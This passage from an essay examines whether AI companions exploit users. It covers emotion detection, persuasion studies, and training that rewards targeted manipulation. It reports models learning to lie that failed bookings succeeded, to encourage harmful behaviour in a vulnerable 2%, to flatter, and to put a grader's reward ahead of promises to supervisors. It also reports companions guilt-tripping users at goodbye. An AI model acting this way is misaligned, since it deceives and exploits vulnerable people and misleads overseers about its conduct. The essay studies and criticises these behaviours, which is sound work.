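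The test is harder to apply when the product has shaped the user's own judgement. The philosopher Richard Lippke raised this problem for Arrington. If advertising persuades people that buying things will make them happy, they will approve of the desires it gives them. An AI companion could have a similar effect if it told a user for months that nobody else understood her. Christman's second condition is meant to exclude such cases, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether she had reached her view freely.

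Sixth Tone interviewed a user surnamed Chen who had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a chatbot she had modelled on her former boyfriend. According to the article, she became addicted to the chats, which made her cling to the past. She also said she would "be very willing to pay" to have the chatbot back. A company that looked only at her spending would count her as a satisfied customer. The words "without regret" in Arrington's phrase are important because Arrington's kleptomaniac also steals repeatedly, and a company can't tell from sales figures whether customers regret what they bought.

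A desire isn't bad just because a product created it. A good piano teacher gives her pupils a love of practising, and Arrington pointed out that he hadn't always liked Satie's music. But a company can't use a preference it created as its main evidence that the product is good for people. It also needs to know how the rest of their lives is going.

"People like it" is an even weaker answer to a complaint about unfair terms. The hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is delighted to have it but still has a complaint about the price. A defender might reply that competitors will undercut any company that overcharges, but that helps new customers more than it helps someone who would have to leave months of shared conversations behind to switch.

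### What she would accept the next morning

On the permissive view, the companion in the running case does nothing wrong when it comforts the woman and lets her go (a), and it had to recognise her distress to do this well.

It also allows the company to offer her voice calls at the usual ten dollars (b), even if the company chose that evening because she was lonely. Shops also time their offers to customers' needs, for example by putting umbrellas by the door when it rains. Defenders who use Aylsworth's test would add that she must be able to accept the timing once she knows about it, and ten dollars with an easy refund is a small enough commitment to leave the decision to her.

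Defenders are likely to disagree about the fifteen-dollar offer (c). Some would say that she saw the price and agreed to it, and that businesses often charge people different amounts. Anyone who makes calm endorsement the test of consent should reject the surcharge, because very few people, when calm, would accept having paid five dollars more because they were upset. Student discounts at a cinema pass that test, since most people who pay full price know why students pay less and don't mind.

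The companion's claim that it will be hurt if she leaves (d) is normally illegitimate because it is deceptive, since there is no good reason to think it true. The exception is when the user has asked for this. Aylsworth notes that even Crisp accepted that people can agree to let a skilful actor manipulate their emotions, and an adult might enjoy a companion who plays a jealous lover in the same spirit. The user would need to have chosen the role themselves and be able to switch it off. The exception doesn't apply to the woman in this case, who only said goodnight.

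## Whether systems can detect and use emotional states and suggestibility

The fifteen-dollar offer in the running case works only if the system can tell that the woman is distressed and her distress makes her more willing to pay. These are separate questions, because a system might gain nothing from detecting moods accurately, and the company might still make money if detection is poor.

### Reading emotion from faces, voices and text

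Early commercial emotion-recognition software mostly analysed faces. Its makers trained it on photographs that people had labelled as angry, sad or happy, so it learned which emotions observers see in a face. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed about a thousand studies to see how well facial expressions match feelings. They found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Software that detects scowls very accurately can therefore still be poor at detecting anger.

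Software that detects emotion from the voice measures features such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. It works better on recordings of actors, who make their emotions obvious, than on ordinary conversation. A high, fast voice suggests that someone is worked up, but she may be furious or thrilled. Heart rate, which many watches now measure, has the same problem.

Most AI companies have only text from which to judge a user's emotions. Users often say how they feel, as the woman in the running case does, but a message like "fine, bit tired" is much harder to interpret. In 2020, researchers at Google published GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that readers had labelled with 27 emotions. The researchers' model scored 0.46 on average, on a scale where 1 means finding every example of an emotion with no false alarms. The readers often disagreed about the labels, and nobody asked the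 people who wrote the comments what they had felt.

Language models do much better, at least on written tests. Katja Schlegel and colleagues reported in 2025 that six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. A typical question describes what happened to someone and asks what that person most likely feels. The question includes all the relevant information, but a short message to a chatbot may not. The scores are therefore evidence of considerable knowledge about emotions, but they don't measure how often a model would correctly judge what a particular user feels at a given moment.

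### Why a weak detector can still pay

Suppose an app has 1,000 users one evening, of whom 50 (5%) are distressed. Its detector flags 80% of the distressed users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 40 distressed users and 95 of the 950 who are fine, so it is wrong about roughly 70% of the 135 people it flags. But about 30% of the flagged users are distressed, compared with 5% of all users, so the company is about six times as likely to reach a distressed person by picking at random from the flagged group as from all users.

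Suppose each subscription earns the company $10, and 20% of distressed users would buy one if they saw an offer, compared with only 2% of other users. Each offer also costs the company 50 cents on average, because some users find pop-ups annoying and leave.

| | Offer to all users | Offer to flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| Offers made | 1,000 | 135 |
| Sales to distressed users | 10 | 8 |
| Sales to other users | 19 | 1.9 |
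| Earnings from sales | $290 | $99 |
| Cost of annoying people | $500 | $67.50 |
| Result | −$210 | +$31.50 |

The offer loses money if everyone sees it but makes money if only flagged users do, even though most of them aren't distressed. A seller can use a test that is wrong 70% of the time because an unwanted offer costs so little, whereas a doctor couldn't prescribe drugs based on such a test.

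A surcharge requires a more accurate detector than a well-timed offer does, because users wrongly flagged as distressed may refuse the higher price. Suppose all 135 flagged users would pay $10, and the company asks them for $15. If all 40 distressed users accept but 48 of the other 95 refuse, the company gains $5 from each of 87 people and loses $10 from each of 48, leaving it $45 worse off. With figures like these, a company with a weak detector would do better to time the ordinary offer to a user's mood (b) than to raise the price (c).

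Misreading people can also backfire when a system adapts what it says to them. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Appeals fitted to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones, while correctly fitted appeals beat generic ones in only one study. A cheerful user might similarly lose patience with an AI companion that keeps consoling her.

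### Fitting a message to a person

Researchers have mostly studied personalisation in which a model adapts its arguments to someone's lasting characteristics, such as age, politics or personality, rather than to their emotional state at the time.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people spend about ten minutes debating either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when two people debated without it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

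The trial leaves open whether the personal information helped GPT-4 at all. The researchers first reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in that comparison. After the correction, the odds were 49% higher with the information, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (p = 0.07).

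A much larger set of experiments suggests that it helps a little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They tried three ways of personalising the arguments, such as telling the model what the participant thought at the start and why. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. (The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.)

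These were arguments about politics, and people may be easier to sway when they ask for personal advice. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as money, health and relationships. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user rely on it emotionally and playing down support from elsewhere. In some it also had a profile of the user's personality, values and life goals. With a harmful aim, the model moved people's beliefs by 10.4 points out of 100 when it had a profile and by 9.7 points when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

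The model did use the profiles, since human raters who read a sample of the conversations scored those with a profile as clearly more personalised. Shen and colleagues suggest that models already respond well to whatever a user says, so a profile adds little. This seems plausible, because a user who asks for advice usually explains her situation. It also means a company could influence her without first building a detailed file on her.

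### Agents with a hidden aim

In Shen and colleagues' study, the model's hidden aim affected users' beliefs much more than the information it had about them. When the aim was good for users, such as encouraging them to seek support from other people, their beliefs barely moved in the intended direction. This may be because many participants already agreed with the advice, so they had less room to change.

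In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices rather than beliefs. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying far more than necessary or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants then discussed the options with an assistant that either tried to help them or secretly promoted a harmful option.

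In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42% and 13%. A third assistant, with the same hidden aims plus a list of established psychological tactics, was about as effective as the manipulative assistant. Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant considered it helpful.

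The helpful assistant gave good advice, so part of the gap comes from people not having that advice. The researchers were also right to screen out people whose mental or physical health might have made the study distressing for them, but this probably excluded many of the people who would be easiest to exploit.

The largest recent trial, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), consisted of nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro and could then commit real money in line with their final opinions. The model changed both what people believed and what they did, but the results varied by subject and country.

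Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how much it swayed people. Counting the guilt trips in a companion's messages may therefore be a poor way to judge how well they work. The researchers still treat attempted manipulation as a harm, because it disregards the person's ability to decide for herself.

So a model can sway many people without a profile or any estimate of their mood, and the companion that says it will be hurt if the woman leaves (d) doesn't need either.

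### Timing a message to a mood

None of these trials tested the running case, where the system has information about how the woman feels tonight. In Harry and colleagues' study, people's profiles varied mostly with context, so weak results for personality and demographics don't settle whether mood matters.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is a rare experiment on this. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements along with instructions to guess the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Participants did not learn that the model received their measurements until after the second conversation.

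In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four, they moved towards its position in 53% of the conversations with measurements and 26% of those without. Opinions shifted an average of 0.57 points more with measurements on a seven-point scale, but the confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small.

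The study also doesn't show whether the measurements themselves made the chatbot more persuasive, because when the researchers withheld them, they also removed the instructions to guess the person's state. The instructions alone might have had this effect, since the chatbot asked fewer questions when it had them and so may have sounded more confident. A pilot study gives some reason to think that the measurements mattered. Judges saw the chatbot adapting to emotion in almost every reply when it had both measurements and instructions, but in only 15% when it had instructions alone. However, made-up measurements might have had the same effect. A better comparison would keep the instructions and give the chatbot somebody else's heart rate.

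Wei and colleagues' chatbot adapted its messages but not their timing. A company could test the effect of timing on the offer of voice calls (b) by delaying the offer until the next morning for some users. Outside researchers would need the company's help to run this test, and a company that profited from the timing would have little reason to publish the result.

### Suggestibility and false memories

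Psychologists measure suggestibility by making suggestions and counting how many a person accepts. Gísli Gudjonsson developed the best-known test of this kind in the 1980s to study police interviews. The examiner reads out a short story, asks the person to retell it, and then asks 20 questions, 15 of which are misleading. The examiner then firmly tells the person that they have made mistakes and asks all the questions again. One score counts the misleading suggestions the person accepted the first time, and another counts the answers they changed under pressure.

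Tests of hypnotic suggestibility work differently. In one, the tester tells people that their outstretched arm is getting heavier and watches whether it drops. Someone who scores high on one kind of test won't necessarily score high on the other, so there may be no general "suggestible" type of user for a company to look for.

Chatbots can plant false memories. In a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan and colleagues, 200 people watched a video of a robbery, and some then answered misleading questions about it. Those questioned by a chatbot built on a language model formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who took a written survey. The false memories were just as common a week later. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 with 180 people who had read an article. A chatbot that slipped false details into a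 discussion of the article created more false memories than a written summary containing false details.

In both experiments, the chatbot misled people without first working out who was easiest to mislead, but there is some evidence that models could work this out. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the transcripts of their advice conversations and asked them to predict how much each person's belief had changed. The correlation between predicted and actual change was between 0.38 and 0.46. The predictions were much better than chance but left roughly 80% of the variation unexplained. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference. Sabour and colleagues found a weak link between lower self-esteem and more harmful financial choices.

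Hackenburg and colleagues used predictions of this kind during conversations. They trained a second model to estimate how much a reply would change the participant's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points on the 100-point scale for open models and 0.6 points for commercial models. A company could use the same method to sell subscriptions, with a model that predicts purchases instead of opinions, and such a system might exploit a user's suggestibility without labelling her as suggestible.

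### From Facebook's document to chatbot advertising

*The Australian*, which reported on the leaked 2017 document about teenagers' moods, said Facebook staff had prepared it for one of Australia's largest banks. The document covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers, and described how Facebook could identify moments when young people needed "a confidence boost". Facebook said the data was anonymous.

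In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company could tell when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and had shared this with advertisers. She said that if a girl deleted a selfie, an advertiser could take it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Facebook had earlier denied targeting adverts this way, and its owner, Meta, called her testimony "divorced from reality". Wynn-Williams was a senior employee during the period she described, but she worked on policy and didn't run the advertising systems.

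Even if her account is right, it doesn't show whether adverts timed this way sold more. The document was a sales pitch, which is weak evidence that a technique works, but it suggests that Facebook's staff expected advertisers to want this one.

Facebook had to infer moods from posts, photographs and clicks, but people often tell chatbots how they feel. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose adverts in most countries. The company says it excludes several sensitive subjects, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. But these exclusions might not cover a user's remarks about a lonely weekend or a bad break-up.

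In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. It said that adverts wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers, that advertisers wouldn't see users' conversations and that no adverts would appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. To keep the last promise, OpenAI must be able to recognise conversations about those subjects. It had already estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and that a similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It made these estimates for safety reasons, but the same kind of classifier could either keep adverts away from distressed people or direct adverts towards them.

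### Whether warnings protect users

Susser and colleagues left open whether warnings could stop hidden influence from working. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. In the study, 488 people in the US asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

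About half of the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked every reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and its possible aim.

People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim, while those with it moved only 3.3 points and trusted the chatbot's intentions much less. Yet about 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants who more often went along with the chatbot tended to move further towards its aim. A company could watch for the same pattern to identify the users who are easiest to influence.

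The reduction is large, but it's unclear which part of DISARM produced it. The opening notice might have accounted for most of it. Once they learned that the chatbot was manipulating them, some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds.

It is also unclear how well warnings would work on someone who is attached to a companion, because the participants had only just met this chatbot. A vaguer warning may also do less. After Wei and colleagues told participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils, people rated it as less persuasive. But there was no clear sign that the measurements had less effect on their opinions. (The warning always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the results.)

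The biggest obstacle is identifying the tactics. DISARM could label them because the researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic and an aim before it wrote each reply. When they asked a language model to identify tactics from the text alone, its labels matched those of two human readers little better than chance, and the two readers agreed only moderately with each other. A company is unlikely to show users a plan for manipulating them, and a companion chatbot that has only learned which replies keep people talking may not have one.

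## Whether a system can exploit people when nobody intends it

An AI companion can tell a user that it will be hurt if she leaves, even though nobody at the company wrote that sentence or asked for it. The company may have trained the system only to produce conversations that users rate highly or stay in longer. If so, it is hard to say who, if anyone, took advantage of the woman in the running case.

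### Exploiting someone by mistake

Many people assume that an exploiter must mean to take advantage of someone, and Benn and Lazar make intention part of their definition of exploitation. This fits the way we usually blame exploiters but not people who cause harm by accident. On this view, if an AI companion guilt-trips users because of a quirk in its training, that is a fault its makers ought to fix, but they haven't exploited anybody.

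In *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, Steiner (2017) argues that exploitation, insofar as it is a form of injustice, doesn't have to be intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steiner thinks that one person exploits another when an earlier injustice makes their deal better for him and worse for her than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a landowner illegally drives every other employer out of a valley. A newcomer who knows nothing about this opens a workshop there and pays two dollars an hour, because people accept it. His workers lose as much as they would if he had planned it. The encyclopedia also gives the example of the many American women who once became schoolteachers because law and medicine were closed to them, which gave the public unusually well-qualified teachers. This may have been exploitation even if nobody intended it.

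Steiner's view takes the victim's complaint seriously, but it may count far too many deals as exploitation. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, points out that most everyday deals are probably a little unfair to someone. His bus ticket costs the same every day, although the journey is worth more to him when it rains or he has a class to teach. On most days, either he or the bus company gets slightly more than a fair share, and it's hard to say which. If any unfair gain counted as exploitation, nearly all of us would be exploiters.

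Ferguson therefore adds a condition about what the exploiter knows. On his account, A exploits B if A gains unfairly from B and either believes that these gains wrong B or is to blame for not realising it. This doesn't require intention. In one of his examples, a firm opens a shop in a region to have a presence there, not to save on wages, but foresees that it will be able to pay the staff unfairly low wages. The firm is still to blame for underpaying them.

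This seems right, and it applies easily to a company that trains an AI companion to keep people talking. If the company foresees that the companion will use guilt, it can't excuse itself by saying it only wanted longer conversations. If it couldn't have known, Ferguson would say it gained unfairly without exploiting anyone, while Steiner could still call it exploitation. They would disagree more about the word than about what should happen next, since either way the user has a complaint and the company ought to stop.

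### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

Philosophers have had a similar argument about manipulation. Most of those who write about it think that a manipulator must intend to get someone to do something, according to *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by the philosophers who wrote the paper "Manipulative Machines". *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* disagrees. It imagines an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, measuring interest by how long they watch. The algorithm ends up showing far-right propaganda to everyone, including people who find it repulsive but can't look away. It seems to manipulate these viewers, though the engineer never meant it to.

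However, if we drop intention altogether, too many things count as manipulation. The post describes Daniel, who has been sober for three months and suddenly wants to get drunk when he sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner, with whom he used to drink. The stranger has influenced him without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. The philosophers propose asking why the influence is there. The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching more than they would rationally choose to, whereas the stranger's looks aren't explained by their effect on Daniel.

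Michael Klenk's account changed in a similar direction. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), he defined manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method shows that person any reason to do so. A car salesman who tells a customer how jealous her colleagues will be may be right that she needs a car, but he would have said anything that worked. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares this to "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

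This definition still requires someone with an aim. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function. A subscription page that hides the cancel button has the function of keeping customers subscribed, even if no individual designer wanted to trap them. He also now calls manipulators indifferent to whether they give people reasons, rather than "careless", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

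On this later view, the companion that says it will be hurt (d) manipulates the woman if it says so because similar sentences kept other people talking. But the companion's kind words in (a) may have the same origin. If training favoured comforting replies only because users rated them highly, those replies seem manipulative on Klenk's view too. He accepts a similar result for a politician who gives voters good arguments only because good arguments win elections, and he admits that his account could cover too much generative AI. He also thinks that manipulation is often permissible, for example when parents deal with small children. So we would still need to explain why (d) is worse than (a). "Manipulative Machines" explains this better, since its account covers only influence that bypasses people's judgement, and comforting someone needn't do that.

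The system itself may have intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues define an AI agent's intention in terms of its reasons for choosing what it does. One could look for such reasons by changing the system's situation. If an AI companion stopped saying it would be hurt when the user had already promised to stay, it had probably been saying so to keep her there. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law could treat some AI conduct as intentional without regarding the system as a person or as conscious. But even a system with intentions can't pay compensation or change how it is trained, so we would still have to ask what the company did.

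### How training can single out a few users

Suppose a company trains its AI companion by scoring how it handles each goodbye. The score rises if the user stays or gives a good rating, and falls if she is annoyed. A plain "goodnight" scores 0. A guilt-inducing message scores −1 with the 98% of users who find it irritating, and +5 with the other 2%, who stay.

If the companion sends the message to everyone, the average score is 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 5 = −0.88, so training gets rid of it. But if the companion sends it only to the 2% and says a plain goodnight to everybody else, the average is 0.02 × 5 = +0.10. That average is higher than for saying goodnight to everyone, so training reinforces sending the message only to the 2%.

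The companion doesn't have to identify these users perfectly, because the message is worth sending as long as more than one in six recipients are responsive. The table shows the results for 1,000 users, 20 of whom are responsive, if the companion identifies 16 of them but also selects some of the others by mistake.

| Who gets the message | Responsive users | Other users | Average score over all 1,000 |
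|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 980 | −0.88 |
| Only responsive users | 20 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Users the system picks, with 5% of the others by mistake | 16 | 49 | +0.03 |
| Users the system picks, with 10% of the others by mistake | 16 | 98 | −0.02 |

A system can learn to exploit lonely people without anyone writing a rule about them. During training, it produces slightly different replies, and the ones that score well become more likely in similar conversations. If people who write "I've nobody else to tell" tend to stay when the companion sounds hurt, the system can learn to sound hurt after messages like that. The engineers may see only a small rise in the average score.

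The cause would be easy to miss. If the companion targeted exactly the 2%, someone who read 100 randomly chosen goodbyes would find about two guilt trips, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. Two strange replies would look like glitches. A tester who wrote in a cheerful mood might never see a guilt trip.

### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that training can have this effect. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

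In one setting, the model tried to book tickets for users, but the booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The model soon learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or become violent, because those users rewarded encouragement.

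In these first experiments, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users, as few as 2% of whom gave such ratings. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave properly with everyone else.

The simulation made this easier than it would be in real life. The background information implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Real users don't come with such descriptions, although a companion chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have plenty of clues. The researchers also decided what the simulated users would reward. The results therefore show that a model can learn in training which users are easy to exploit, but not how many real users it could exploit.

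Attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases it led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original.

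Williams and colleagues also let the models write out private reasoning before they replied. Some of this reasoning looked like a plan to manipulate the user, but more often the model gave reasons why the harmful reply was a good idea. A company that searched its system's reasoning for manipulative plans might therefore find mostly justifications for harmful replies.

### Flattery and pleasing the grader

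Sycophancy is the best-known fault that training can produce by accident. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that several AI assistants tended to agree with users' mistaken opinions, and that people who rate answers sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A company that trains a model on such ratings can make it sycophantic without intending to.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

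OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted this, since the episode was embarrassing. The company's quick fix is encouraging, but the update flattered so many people that they could post their conversations and laugh at them together. If it had flattered only a small group of lonely people, who perhaps enjoyed it, the company might have taken much longer to notice.

A model can learn to please its grader without knowing that a grader exists. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for more sophisticated behavior, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

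Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. With a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training, the copy trained on documents saying the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. With a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model seems to have become more sensitive to what the grader rewarded as training went on.

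These versions of o3 had received no safety training, the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and none of the tasks involved emotional influence. But the results are relevant to companions because OpenAI hadn't set out to teach the model to put the grader ahead of its developers. If a company trained a companion to keep users talking, it might similarly learn to work out what earns a high score and do that. The system would then be aiming to keep the woman up late, even if nobody at the company intended it.

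A company could adapt the method to test this by giving different documents to two copies of its companion. One set would say that the company rewards long conversations, and the other that it rewards letting people go to bed. The company could then compare how the two copies say goodbye. Asking a companion what it is trying to do would be less reliable because models sometimes recognise such questions as tests and give the answer they think the testers want, as Højmark and colleagues found.

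### What deployed companions do

In the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, five of the six apps responded to many goodbyes with guilt or similar tactics. This is the best evidence that companions on the market behave like the one in (d). The researchers also checked whether real users say goodbye before they leave. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the proportion rose above half in some of the longest conversations. A goodbye is therefore a useful signal for a company that wants to stop people leaving, especially since its most engaged users say goodbye most often.

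The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies led people to do up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye, though that may still be only a few messages, since people normally do very little at that point. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, but enjoyment didn't. Some people stayed because the companion said it wanted to tell them something, for instance, and others wrote back to object.

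If a company measures engagement by counting messages, a user's reply of "I said I'm going to bed" counts as a success. But in the final experiment, manipulative replies made people more likely to say that they would quit the app, criticise it to others and consider the company legally liable. Needy and coercive replies had the strongest negative effects. Training a system on what happens in the next few minutes would reward the extra messages without accounting for customers who leave the following month.

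So the guilt trips may lose companies money in the long run, but the companies could still have exploited people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, someone who takes an unfair benefit has exploited the other person even if costs he didn't foresee leave him worse off.

The young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed said that their AI companions had begged for love, started arguments and pushed them into sexual conversations they didn't want. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The chat excerpts are good evidence that companions write such things, but the study is much weaker evidence of how often they do, because it was small and the researchers contacted some participants who had already posted about their AI relationships online.

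Chen and Hiniker call these behaviours "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, and that serve the product at the user's expense. This definition is useful because one can apply it without knowing what the company wanted. But Chen and Hiniker also say that the systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", although their evidence comes only from users and they didn't interview anyone who built a companion.

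De Freitas and colleagues are more careful, suggesting that companies may build in these tactics on purpose. None of their studies tests this, and there are at least two other explanations. Training for engagement could have produced the guilt trips, as in the example with the 2%. Or the model could be imitating the clingy lovers in the novels and internet posts it learned from, in which case training for engagement isn't the cause. The suicide threat looks more like melodrama than strategy, since a single screenshot of it could do a company great harm.

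Flourish never used these tactics, which shows that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without them, but not that the other companies chose them deliberately. A public benefit corporation runs Flourish, and at the time of the study the app sold no premium extras.

Finding out which explanation is right would take evidence from inside the companies. If a companion's written instructions tell it to sound sad when people leave, somebody intended that behavior. If guilt trips become more common with each round of training on engagement, that training is the likelier cause. If they were just as common before any such training, the model probably learned them from the text it was first trained on.

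### When a company ought to know

Suppose a man's dog comes home every Saturday with a string of sausages. The first time, he may have no idea where they came from. By the fifth Saturday, he ought to have asked the butcher. If he keeps eating the sausages without asking, he is taking advantage of the butcher, even though he never taught the dog to steal.

On Ferguson's account, the man exploits the butcher once he believes that his free sausages wrong the butcher, or once he is at fault for not believing it. The same goes for a company whose AI companion makes users feel guilty. Its responsibility depends more on what it could have found out since training the system than on what it wanted at the time.

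Companies can find out quite a lot about whether their systems exploit people. De Freitas and colleagues needed no special access for their farewell test, and a company could repeat it on its own product in an afternoon. When a check is this easy and the possible harm is serious, a company that doesn't run it is to blame for not knowing. The five companies whose apps did badly in the study have even less excuse, since anyone can read the results.

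Targeted guilt trips are harder to find, and a small company could honestly miss them. But users are much less able to find them, because each user sees only her own conversations and can't know that the companion says goodnight cheerfully to everyone else. A company that can compare thousands of farewells should be the one to look.

This rule could reward companies for staying ignorant, because a company that never checks for exploitation won't find anything to feel guilty about. Ferguson answers that people who deliberately stay ignorant are normally to blame for not knowing. Even if someone isn't guilty of exploitation because he really couldn't have known, his gain is still unfair.

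Large companies can also be ignorant without any one person intending it. Support staff may read complaints about clingy AI companions while analysts notice that conversations have got longer, but the two groups never share what they know. This seems a poor excuse, because the company decided who reports to whom, and it would surely have put the facts together if they had concerned a fall in revenue.

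Online dating offers a rough precedent. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Match, a dating company, of advertising subscriptions by telling people about messages from accounts that Match had already flagged as probable scammers. Match denied wrongdoing. If the accusation was right, nobody at Match wrote the false declarations of interest, but the company knew about them and used them to sell subscriptions. Match has since come under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising, as Chen and Hiniker mention.

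"Manipulative Machines" goes further, arguing that the algorithm itself is the manipulator and that companies must take appropriate precautions before they release it. Blaming the algorithm need not excuse the company, just as we hold the owner of a dangerous dog responsible because the dog can bite without being told to. After the work of Williams and colleagues and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o, a company that trains on users' approval can hardly say that it had no reason to expect flattery or worse.

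### What developers test and change

Some large developers have started taking these precautions. After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releasing models and delay a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if other results looked good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its safety framework covers in September 2025, and has since run the trials by Akbulut and colleagues.

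Academic researchers have also built tests that compare models from different companies. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) put 13 models through 1,000 scenarios, such as comforting someone or advising them on what to buy. Each model received an objective that the user couldn't see. GPT-4o played the user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for each of 15 manipulative tactics.

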